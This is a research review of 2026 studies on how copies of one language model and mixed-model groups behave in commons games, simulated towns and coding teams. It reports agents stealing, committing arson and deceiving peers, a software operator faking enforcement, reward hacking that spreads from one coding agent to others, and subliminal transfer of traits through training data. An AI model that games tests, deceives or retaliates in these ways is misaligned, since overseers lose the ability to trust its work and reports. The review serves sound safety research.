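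The first simulations used ten simple rule-based agents. Groups of altruists lasted longest when the fish grew back slowly, and half-and-half groups lasted longest when the fish grew back quickly. The amount of regrowth may explain this. In the model, fish grow back fastest when the lake is half full, by *rK*/4 per round, where *r* is the growth rate and *K* is the number of fish the lake can hold. If *K* is 1,000, the slow rate of 0.2 adds at most 50 fish per round, or 5 per agent, and the fast rate of 0.6 adds at most 15 per agent. At the slow rate, there is little room for error, so agents do better if they are cautious from the start. At the fast rate, an overcautious agent can starve while fish are plentiful, but a greedy one still depletes them, so the best catch is somewhere in between.

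Agents in this simulation improve mainly by imitating those that earn more, but imitating an agent with the same habits changes nothing. A uniform group therefore has to wait for small random changes to produce better habits, while a half-and-half group starts with a wide range to choose from.

Gupta and colleagues then replaced the rule-based agents with language models, using one model at a time. Each agent started with an instruction such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and mixed groups combined agents with different instructions. In the poor lake, altruistic instructions helped Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o last longer, while smaller models failed early whatever their instructions. In the rich lake, mixed groups were no longer consistently the best. Language-model agents read about their peers' results but did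 not copy their strategies outright, and they tended to stick to the norm they started with, which leaves little benefit from mixing norms.

The choice of model also affected how long groups survived far more than the instructions did. In the rich lake, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the share of altruists accounted for 2%. Giving copies different instructions may therefore add much less variety than using different models, though the study never put two models in one group.

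Agreeing on an explicit rule helped more than imitation did. In tests on three of the models, groups that could vote on a common limit but not learn from successful peers lasted 27.1 rounds on average. Groups that could learn from peers but not vote lasted 17.6, and groups that could do neither lasted 16.2.

### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked six models to write either "collective" or "exploitative" strategies for three games. The strategies then ran as computer programs in groups of 4 to 256 and could not communicate or impose fines.

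The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported that newer models tended to produce worse group results when agents put their own gain first. In groups of copies told to exploit, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies earned the lowest possible payoff in a public goods game. In a game about a renewable resource, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most of the instructions were collective. The older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better under the same conditions.

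The most likely reason is that the newer models were better at following a selfish instruction. Mistral's selfish strategies hardly differed from its cooperative ones, while almost all of Claude's selfish strategies defected consistently. When every instruction was collective, Claude was the only model to achieve the best possible result in the resource game at every group size. The finding therefore reflects what users ask for as much as the models' own tendencies. A May 2026 revision, which covers three models, no longer includes the claim that newer models are worse.

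Without fines, an agent can punish a defector only by defecting too, which hurts contributors as well as defectors. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, the software doubles each contribution of 1 point and splits the result equally among the group. When an agent stops contributing, each other member's payoff falls by half a point per round in a group of four, but by only 0.03 points in a group of 64. In a large group, that loss is too small to deter anyone.

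Punishment can also misfire. In a game where the group suffers a disaster unless half its members contribute, some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies used rotas, such as having even-numbered players contribute in even-numbered rounds, although the prompt had ruled out relying on such schedules. The copies shared weights but had no shared norm, so these strategies typically defected to punish players for breaking a rota those players knew nothing about. Groups of 16 or more did extremely badly.

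Willis and colleagues also simulated a market with 512 users, initially spread evenly across the six models and two instructions. After each set of games, most users switched towards the options that had earned more. They ran 100 simulations for each game and group size and measured where the group results fell between the worst and best possible.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
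| Public goods | 20% | 12% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 52% | 20% |
| Renewable resource | 73% | 5% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies won all 300 simulations, and in 298 of them the winning strategies were Claude's. Cooperation won only in the resource game with groups of four. A small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators and then earns so much that others imitate its members. If half the users cooperate, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only cooperators. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 quintillion. Selfish strategies also dominated in groups of 64 in the revised version, and groups achieved between 4% and 23% of the possible range.

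In the public goods game with groups of 64, one combination of model and instruction captured more than three quarters of the market after 14 generations on average. Users who each choose the option with the highest payoff can thus turn a mixed-model population into a nearly single-model one that follows a harmful norm.

### Enforcement in a simulated town

If members won't punish one another reliably, an institution can do it for them. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), for example, one agent in a public goods game acts as leader and can fine the others. This frees ordinary members from the cost of punishing, but nobody can fine the leader, who is also a copy in a single-model population.

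Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, added enforcement to a version of an earlier simulated town that had no penalties. Ten copies of a Grok model, each with its own profile, could move, talk, work, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The first experiment varied how crimes were handled. Depending on the condition, crimes went unpunished, led to penalties if an agent reported them and the report was proven, or were impossible because the software blocked them. Proof came either from witnesses, with success rates taken from Australian crime statistics, or from a signed record of every action. Agents could report crimes only at the police station in the first experiment, but from anywhere in the second. Each condition had five runs, which lasted three game days in the first experiment and two in the second.

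One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes, so the table separates its effect from that of the others.

| Condition | Total crimes | Crimes per game day | Per game day, without Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| Penalties, witness proof | 267 | 17.8 | 1.2 |
| Penalties, signed record | 260 | 17.3 | 0.6 |
| Crimes refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report from anywhere, witness proof | 154 | 15.4 | 2.8 |
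| Report from anywhere, signed record | 118 | 11.8 | 1.1 |

Penalties did not reduce crime overall. In the second experiment, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 penalties, and a penalised agent typically committed its next crime one game hour later. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The other agents committed fewer crimes when the signed record made proof certain, but the pattern was inconsistent when proof depended on witnesses. Their prompts also stated how likely proof was, and that statement alone may have changed their behaviour.

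Even an agent that cared only about its score would have had reason to commit crimes. A crime earned 80 points of influence, which determined an agent's pay, and the offender lost 210 points if a report was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes in the second experiment, so the expected penalty was about 69 points if every report was proven. For intimidation, the most common crime, it was about 34 points when proof depended on witnesses. If every report was proven, the expected penalty would have cancelled out the gain once agents reported 38% of crimes.

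Offenders took revenge on agents that reported them. In the first experiment, they committed 28 crimes against their reporters under witness proof and 33 under the signed record. Like the punishers in the public goods game, the reporters therefore took a loss while everyone else shared the benefit.

Some copies still reported Anchor, which shows that copies don't always excuse one another. But Anchor's crimes came from its profile, which the other copies didn't have. The experiment doesn't show whether copies would report a violation that they were all inclined to commit because of their shared weights.

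The town is a narrow test. Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose Grok because its population had been the most violent in the original town, and they set the rewards for crime high enough to produce at least ten crimes per game day without enforcement. There was one main offender, and results varied greatly between runs. Two of the three researchers designed the system behind the signed record, and all three designed the rules that block crimes. However, they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

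When the software refused to carry out crimes, it prevented them in every run, by design. This doesn't depend on agents being willing to punish or report, so second-order free-riding and leniency between copies can't weaken it. But the ban has to cover every harmful action. In an earlier test where the software allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run reached the limit on intimidation and then started punching.

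Someone also has to run the system that refuses crimes, and that operator can cheat. In a final experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town's software and cheated. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and accepted all 55 of its own false accusations against agents of the other two. The agents of the two honest organisations did little to protect themselves. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded, and no agent proposed expelling any of the cheating organisation's agents. When the organisations checked one another's actions instead, the same cheating had no effect.

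## One-model and mixed-model societies compared directly

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran every agent in their town on one Grok model, but the simulation they imitated also included a mixed population. In that simulation, *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of a town for 15 days, four with a single model each and one with all four models together. This seems to be the most direct comparison yet between a society of copies and a society of different models. Akkil and colleagues, who work at Emergence AI, concluded that whether an agent keeps the rules depends partly on the population around it.

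### Five towns

Every town started with ten agents with the same set of profiles, such as a risk researcher, a conflict mediator and a community anchor. The agents had more than 120 tools, lasting memories and over 40 places to visit. They died if they ran out of energy, and recharging took credits, which they earned mainly by pitching their achievements to one another for a vote. They could also pass laws. The rules prohibited violence, theft, arson and deception, but breaking them carried no penalty.

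The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. The mixed town had three Gemini, three Grok, two GPT-5-mini and two Claude agents. The crime totals below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a summary on Emergence AI's website.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes in favour of proposals | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 98% | 18 |
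| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 5 |
| Grok | 0, within four days | 183 | 55–85% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | About 55% | 12 |

The Grok town had fewer crimes than the Gemini town only because it ended sooner. Both had at least 4.5 crimes per agent per day. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that the Grok agents seem to have died from lack of energy rather than violence, some of them while holding credits that would have paid for a recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents also neglected to keep themselves alive, though they rarely broke a rule.

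### Near-unanimity among copies

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. Angelo (2026) wrote in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that all 332 were in favour, but a 98% approval rate would mean about 325. Akkil and colleagues regard approval rates above 85% as rubber-stamping.

The voting system could hide dissent. A law needed the support of seven of the ten agents, and the proposer's vote counted automatically, so a proposal passed as soon as six others had voted for it. Three agents could have disliked every law and kept quiet, and the voting record would not show it. The Claude town's average of 5.7 votes per proposal suggests that voting usually stopped at about the sixth vote.

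Even if all ten agents agreed, their agreement would be weak evidence that the laws were good. The same model wrote and judged each proposal, so a law that one copy thought worth proposing would probably appeal to the others too. The agents did have instructions not to vote for everything, and the town's constitution required independent judgement. One way to test whether they really agreed or merely failed to object would be to plant a few harmful proposals, which agents that had weighed the earlier laws should reject.

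The mixed town cast more votes than any other, and only about 55% were in favour. DigiconAsia reports that the town rejected 37% of its proposals. This shows that its agents disagreed more, but it isn't evidence that they chose better laws. The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, and the mixed town added 15.

One of the Claude town's first laws required public research claims to be testable, yet the town also had the most verified deceptions. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, although the town's ledger showed it had some left. Akkil and colleagues used a Gemini model to flag possible deceptions and checked each one against the ledger and other records. They excluded 11 other messages in which Claude agents spread false claims as part of experiments they had announced.

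The lead of 18 to 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. The same lie told to five agents counts as five deceptions, and the 29 flagged messages in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude town also had ten living agents for 15 days, whereas the Grok town lasted four days. The two towns had about the same number of deceptions per agent per day. The Gemini model may also have missed some lies by Gemini agents. Still, the Claude agents broke some rules, even though they had no recorded crimes.

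### Composition and interaction

A mixed group can differ from a group of copies because its members bring different habits (a composition effect), because they change each other's behavior (an interaction effect), or both. Only an interaction effect would support the conclusion that an agent's respect for rules depends on the population around it.

Akkil and colleagues report the share of each model's actions that broke a rule, in its own town and in the mixed one. They did not calculate how many violations to expect from each model in the mixed town if mixing had changed nobody's behaviour, but a rough estimate is the model's rate in its own town multiplied by the number of actions its agents took in the mixed town.

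| Model | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Violations expected in the mixed town | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 276 | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 105 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 4 | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 0 | 3 |
| All | | | 385 | 237 |

Based only on which models were in it, the mixed town would be expected to have about 385 violations, but it had 237. Grok accounts for almost two thirds of the difference. The two Claude agents also took about half of all actions in the mixed town, which lowered its overall violation rate to 1.4% without requiring any agent to behave differently.

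The survival results also suggest that interaction had an effect, but in the opposite direction. If the agents had fared as they did among their copies, all three Gemini agents and both Claude agents would have survived in the mixed town. Only three agents survived there, including both Claude agents, so at least two Gemini agents died. In the Gemini-only town, all ten agents survived.

### Why Grok's rate fell

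Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. Roles could also explain part of the fall in their crime. Anchor, the main offender in the all-Grok town of Hyland-Wood and colleagues, ran on Gemini in the original mixed town and committed only three crimes there. The mixed town's Grok agents therefore did not include the profile most likely to make a Grok agent offend. But roles cannot explain the whole fall, because crime in the original Grok town was more widespread. Five agents broke rules there on the first day, and the risk researcher broke them in 3.6% of its actions.

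Grok agents also tended to retaliate. In their own town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor immediately punched back. An hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. If each crime by a Grok agent led to 0.9 further crimes on average when all nine of its peers ran on Grok, one unprovoked crime would result in 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, crimes, including the first. In the mixed town, only two of a Grok agent's nine peers ran on Grok. If only those two retaliated, each crime would lead to 0.2 more, and one unprovoked crime would result in a total of 1.25. That is an eighth as many crimes, even with every Grok agent as ready to offend and retaliate as before.

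The 0.9 is invented, and the Gemini agents also provoked the Grok agents in many other ways. The example shows only that a large interaction effect can occur without any change in what the agents accept as normal.

### Normative drift

Akkil and colleagues use the term *normative drift* for a change in an agent's rule-keeping caused by the norms that the population around it acts on. The evidence for drift is mainly that Grok and Gemini agents, which had high violation rates, broke rules less often in the mixed town. The low rates of Claude and GPT-5-mini rose there, but this is weaker evidence because Claude's rate started at zero and could not have fallen, and GPT-5-mini's rise rests on five violations in one town and two in the other.

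The explanation could also fit almost any result. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority", but when they praise the Claude agents for keeping up their research, they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. Flora broke a rule in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor, the third Gemini agent, in 0.6%. These three Gemini agents thus differed from each other much more than Gemini agents differed between towns.

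Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues think the levelling off might reflect restraint that developed within the population. Emergence AI gives a simpler explanation, which is that seven of the ten agents had died by then.

### Three acts by one Claude agent

The claim that good agents learn bad norms from others depends on the Claude agents, which committed three violations in 8,168 actions. One of the two, Kade, committed all three on the tenth day. By then Flora had been setting fire to buildings for almost a week and had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade threatened Flora once and stole its credits twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, broke no rule in about 4,000 actions. It published a statistical study of the town's behaviour and laid bricks for a monument to agents that had died.

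Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town, and the agent with the same profile in the Claude town took 1,826. If agents with this profile averaged one such episode per 4,122 actions in any town, there would be a 64% chance of seeing none in 1,826. The other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but none of them lived near an agent that had committed arson.

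Kade's conduct looks more like retaliation than the adoption of a new norm. An agent that had come to see theft as normal would probably have stolen from others too, and kept doing it, but Kade acted only against Flora and only on one day. In a town that punished nobody, this was close to the peer punishment that copies rarely carry out. An operator should still worry about it, because the rules did not allow theft in response to arson. Claude agents could have been equally disposed to retaliate in both towns, with nothing to trigger it in one of them. If they do have this disposition, a test among well-behaved copies would not reveal it, which is a reason to test agents in mixed populations before deployment.

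Deception moved in the opposite direction. Claude agents accounted for 18 verified deceptions in their own town and none of the 12 in the mixed one. It isn't safe to conclude from three acts that living with other models corrupts Claude, or from these counts that it makes Claude more honest.

The company's own summary probably led the press to overstate the three acts. Emergence AI wrote that Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. Euronews (2026) reported that Claude agents "did contribute to the crime", and Yetman (2026) wrote in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* that they "did record crimes". Neither mentioned that there were three. Verdict and DigiconAsia also wrote of Claude-based agents in the plural, although only one of the two agents had committed any of the acts.

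### One reported run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one run of each. They say that each town's overall character stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims about the models. The variation could be large. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their town three times without enforcement and counted between 0 and 33 crimes. In a later condition, five runs under identical rules produced between 2 and 123 crimes. A difference between single runs as small as 5.3% versus 4.2% may therefore be due to chance.

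Their town is the nearest thing to a replication, but it tests little of the original result. It had no mixed population. The original software is not public, so they rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs. In their first two trial runs, every agent died from lack of energy. They then adjusted the rules until the town resembled the original Grok one, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation.

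The original counts also conflict. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper reports 237. The paper also lists 28 arsons by Flora in one place and 56 in another. Different definitions may partly explain the conflicts. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's online guide to the project, counts intimidation as a crime. The paper's definition leaves it out, although the paper's count for Kade includes a threat.

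Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions of the models because long runs with ten agents are expensive, and newer versions have since replaced them. Emergence AI has announced a second season with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, and another mixed town. It does not seem to have published results yet.

### Smaller experiments that mix models

Shorter games allow many more runs. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play a 20-round public goods game five times for each set-up. They tested six models that are now old and counted an agent as cooperating in any round in which it contributed anything.

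Copies of Qwen Plus never contributed when they couldn't talk to one another, and contributed 62% of the time when they could. If a Qwen agent had also contributed 62% of the time in a group with four Claude agents, the group's cooperation rate would have been about 92%. It was 99.5%, so Qwen must have contributed nearly every time. The agents in this group couldn't punish one another and didn't know which models the others ran on. This is stronger evidence than Emergence World provides that a population can change an agent's behavior, at least for the better.

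Other models can also make an agent less cooperative. Copies of Grok 3 cooperated 95% of the time when they could talk. In mixed groups with both Grok and Qwen but no manager, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can restrain one defector but not two. Their results also suggest that whether Grok defected depended on which models it was grouped with.

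Some groups elected a manager who could reward and punish the others. Groups of copies held 27 elections and never replaced their first manager, while mixed groups replaced theirs in 8.3% of elections. The copies' consistency resembles the Claude town's near-unanimity, but the difference between copies and mixed groups could easily be chance. If copies replaced their managers at the same 8.3% rate, they would still go 27 elections without a change about 10% of the time.

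Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied the mix more systematically. Each game gave six players 40 units apiece and lasted ten rounds. Every round, a player could add nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. Unless the total reached 120 by the end, the players risked losing everything they had kept. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in every possible pair. For each pair, they varied the split of the six seats from one and five to five and one, for 1,500 mixed games in all.

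Most of the models barely adapted. Four of the five contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target, whenever there was any risk of loss. When five scripted partners contributed nothing, which put the target out of reach, every model still contributed something, even though contributing nothing would have been more profitable.

Mixing still changed the results, because a group's composition can decide whether it succeeds even when there is no interaction effect. Six copies that each contribute exactly 20 reach the target of 120. If a model that skips the last round replaces one of them, the pool stops at 118 and the group misses the target. At a 90% risk of loss, each of the other five players then keeps an average of 2 units instead of 20, although none of them has changed its behaviour. If those five had been copies of a model that contributes more than its share, they would have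 made up the shortfall.

Communication may explain why the two studies differ. Seyedin and colleagues' agents could make promises and pressure one another, while Huynh and colleagues' agents saw only one another's contributions. The prompt in Huynh and colleagues' study also hinted at an equal split, which gave the models an obvious default. Emergence World's agents talked to one another and kept memories for days, so interaction probably mattered more there than in Huynh and colleagues' study, but one mixed run isn't enough to tell how much more.

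### An experiment that could settle the question

In Emergence World's mixed town, a Claude agent had peers that both ran on other models and behaved worse. An experiment could vary these separately, by placing one Claude agent with nine peers in each of four towns:

| | Peers told to keep the rules | Peers told to break them |
|---|---|---|
| **Peers are copies of the agent** | Town 1 | Town 2 |
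| **Peers run on another model** | Town 3 | Town 4 |

If the agent broke rules equally often in towns 2 and 4, the cause would be its peers' conduct, whether or not they were copies. If it also behaved differently in town 1 than in town 3, the choice of model would matter in some other way. The researchers would have to check that both sets of peers followed their instructions equally well, because Grok and Claude might differ in how readily they commit arson when instructed to.

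The same experiment should then use ordinary instructions and vary the number of copies from one to ten, as Huynh and colleagues did with their six seats. Each model should take each profile in turn, so that no model always gets Anchor. Comparing the towns day by day, while they have the same number of living agents, would keep early deaths from distorting the rates.

Two further tests would separate drift from retaliation. Researchers could count violations against agents that had done no harm separately from those against offenders. They could also move the agent, with its memory intact, from a lawless town to a peaceful one. If it kept stealing from harmless neighbours, that would mean it had taken on a different norm. If it stopped at once, it had probably only been reacting to what the others did.

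Each town would need several runs, because with one run of each, chance could explain any result. If an episode like Kade's occurred in five of ten runs in one town and none of ten in another, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made energy run down five times faster so that they could use short runs, and they set a cost limit of $14 on some two-day runs. Forty runs at that price would cost less than $600, though changes that take as long to develop as Kade's would need longer runs.

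## How rule-breaking spreads from agent to agent

When two copies of a model break the same rule, the cause may be contagion, in which one agent changes its behaviour because of another, or a correlated error, in which both were inclined to break the rule from the start. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents can also go wrong together because of something in their shared environment, such as a file in a common codebase. Isolating agents from one another stops contagion but doesn't fix a shared disposition or a shared file. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to vary what an agent sees of the others' behaviour and keep everything else the same.

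### A test that honest code could not pass

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem and some visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade getting round the tests, for example with code that recognises the faulty test's input and returns the wrong answer that test expects. They told agents to write ABORT and explain why if they could not complete the task. The first 14 experiments all used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

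When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two figures probably overstate contagion, because the agents wrote the record themselves. Some problems tempt agents more than others, and an agent working on a tempting problem is more likely to see a cheat in the record and also more likely to cheat whether or not it sees one. A later experiment avoided this by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained.

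| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Most agents on all three models cheated after seeing a single example, so in the terms of the threshold models described earlier, most had a threshold of one or less. But 44% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated with no accepted cheat to copy, so their cheating was not contagion. Similarly, 33% of agents cheated in the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. Many copies had read the same sentence and separately drawn the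 same conclusion from it. In a team of 16, a rate of 33% means about five cheats before any member has influenced another.

### Permission and method

When an agent sees a cheat labeled as accepted, the label suggests that the system tolerates cheating, and the code shows a method that works. Vaid separated these two influences by showing agents the same cheat with different labels.

Neither a method nor permission alone explains why agents cheated. Permission had an effect, since adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. The sentence about acceptance also made lone agents cheat when they were shown no code. But most agents copied a cheat even when it had been rejected, so the method had an effect too.

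In another experiment, an AI reviewer assigned the labels. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too. It is unclear how many of the 59 cheated because of what they saw, because in other experiments agents with an empty record cheated between 0% and 44% of the time, depending largely on their instructions.

Vaid also measured how closely the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, resembled its activity when told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told cheating was allowed), the model's activity scored 0.49 when the cheat was labeled as accepted and 0.35 when the same cheat had no labels. The confidence intervals overlap, so this result adds little to the label experiments.

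Both mechanisms seem to be at work, and neither strictly requires another agent. When the cheat appeared in the record as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still copied it, compared with all 84 when it was a teammate's. The ban on cheating was partly working as a norm, since many agents stopped following it after seeing a teammate break it. But the approval came from a program that checked code, so agents could learn little from it about what their teammates thought they should do.

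The change in behaviour was mostly stored in the context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, then started a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, cheated on the second 70% of the time. The rate was 32% for agents that had seen no cheat and 39% for fresh copies that took over with only the first agent's notes. Restarting agents should therefore remove most of the tendency to cheat, provided the new agents don't read the old record.

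### Networks of 256 agents

The largest experiment had 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 honest agents that always submitted correct code. On the first problem, when the honest agents were silent, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

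The initial 11% is about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so much of that early cheating cannot have come from it. In a follow-up, 14% of agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. This suggests that some agents cheated because the failures taught them that honest code would not pass. The later rise is better evidence of contagion, as is the finding that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, which supplied a third of the experiment's submissions, no ordinary agent cheated, not even those next to the planted cheater.

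Warnings worked best when they appeared in the team chat before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. In another experiment, where agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. A note in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference.

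### What a mixed team would change

The model Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid tested the models one at a time and does not report a team that combined them, so the effect of mixing has to be inferred.

A resistant model could supply the warnings, but it would have to post them in the chat before the first acceptance. The instructions told agents to write ABORT in their submissions, so an obedient Claude agent might put its report in the record, where warnings had the least effect.

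A susceptible model could instead be the first to cheat. In the table, gpt-4.1 has a 9% chance of cheating when the record contains no accepted cheats. If four copies act independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.91⁴, or 31%. Replacing one copy with gpt-5.6-luna, which has a 44% chance of cheating, raises this to 58%. Replacing one with Claude Opus 5.5 instead lowers it from 31% to 25%. After the first cheat, the rate for the remaining gpt-4.1 agents jumps to 86%.

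Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, paired different models. They trained small open models until they cheated on coding tests, then gave the cheating models' code to other models as examples from a teammate. The table shows how often each model cheated after reading five submissions from a cheating model based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

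| Model reading the code | Submissions that cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, without the training | 0% |

Cheating can spread between models that don't share an origin. Much stronger models from other developers copied it, while the model most closely related to the source didn't copy it at all, perhaps because it lacked the skill. An operator who adds a cheap model to a team of capable ones could therefore introduce a habit that the others pick up.

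The ranking also differs from Vaid's, where Claude resisted and every OpenAI model tested was susceptible. The two studies used different model versions and different tasks. Vaid's agents could not pass honestly and had an explicit way out, whereas Hu and colleagues' problems had honest solutions. A model that resists in one set-up may not resist in another. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes cheated when its first attempt failed and it could try again with feedback, in 15% of cases after seeing three examples and 25% after seeing ten.

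Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as agents pass code along a chain. Suppose a small share *x* of the passing submissions in circulation are cheats, and each agent reads *k* of them. Its chance of seeing a cheat is about *kx*. If it sees one, it cheats successfully with probability *θ*. Otherwise it passes honestly with probability *u*. The share of cheats among the next passing submissions is then about *kxθ*/*u*, so each step multiplies the share by

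*R* = *kθ*/*u*

Cheating dies out if *R* is below 1 and grows if *R* is above 1. With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1, *R* is 0.63 on easy problems that agents solve 80% of the time, and 2 on hard problems that they solve 25% of the time. *R* is lower on easy problems because there are more honest solutions to dilute the cheats. In the experiments, cheating grew along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard problems, and the code comments defending it became more persuasive further along the chains.

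After the original cheater, every agent in a chain ran on the same model, but the formula also works for a mixed pool if *θ* and *u* are averaged over its members. If half the agents on the hard problems run on a model that never cheats and is equally good at coding, *θ* halves and *R* falls from 2 to 1, just enough to stop the growth. If the model that never cheats also never solves a hard problem, *u* halves as well and *R* stays at 2, so adding such a model helps only if it can solve some of the hard problems.

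### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Shared origin matters much more for subliminal learning, a kind of transmission that Cloud and colleagues named in 2025. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student model on the lists. The student often came to name cats as its favourite animal, although nothing in the lists mentioned them. The preference carried over when teacher and student came from the same base model, but they did not find this effect between independently initialised models.

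In a simplified version of their explanation, the teacher's weights are the student's starting weights plus a small change *d*. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The inner product of that direction with *d* is |*Jd*|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher's change and will usually move it closer. This argument does not apply to a student with different starting weights.

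Later work suggests that subliminal learning works much better when teacher and student share a base model, but doesn't strictly require it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When both starting weights and data order differed, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between an OLMo and a Qwen model. In the set-up used in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), however, students with a different base acquired the trait just as strongly.

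The effect also depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) attributed it to LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) partly corrected this. With 25,800 number lists, a student trained with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also pass on the preference, but only with far more data.

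Deployed copies usually have fixed weights, so they can't pick up a trait from one another through training while they work. The risk arises when a firm trains the next version of a model on its agents' output, and it is greatest when both versions start from the same base model. Filtering the output for bad behaviour would not remove a trait that leaves no readable trace in it.

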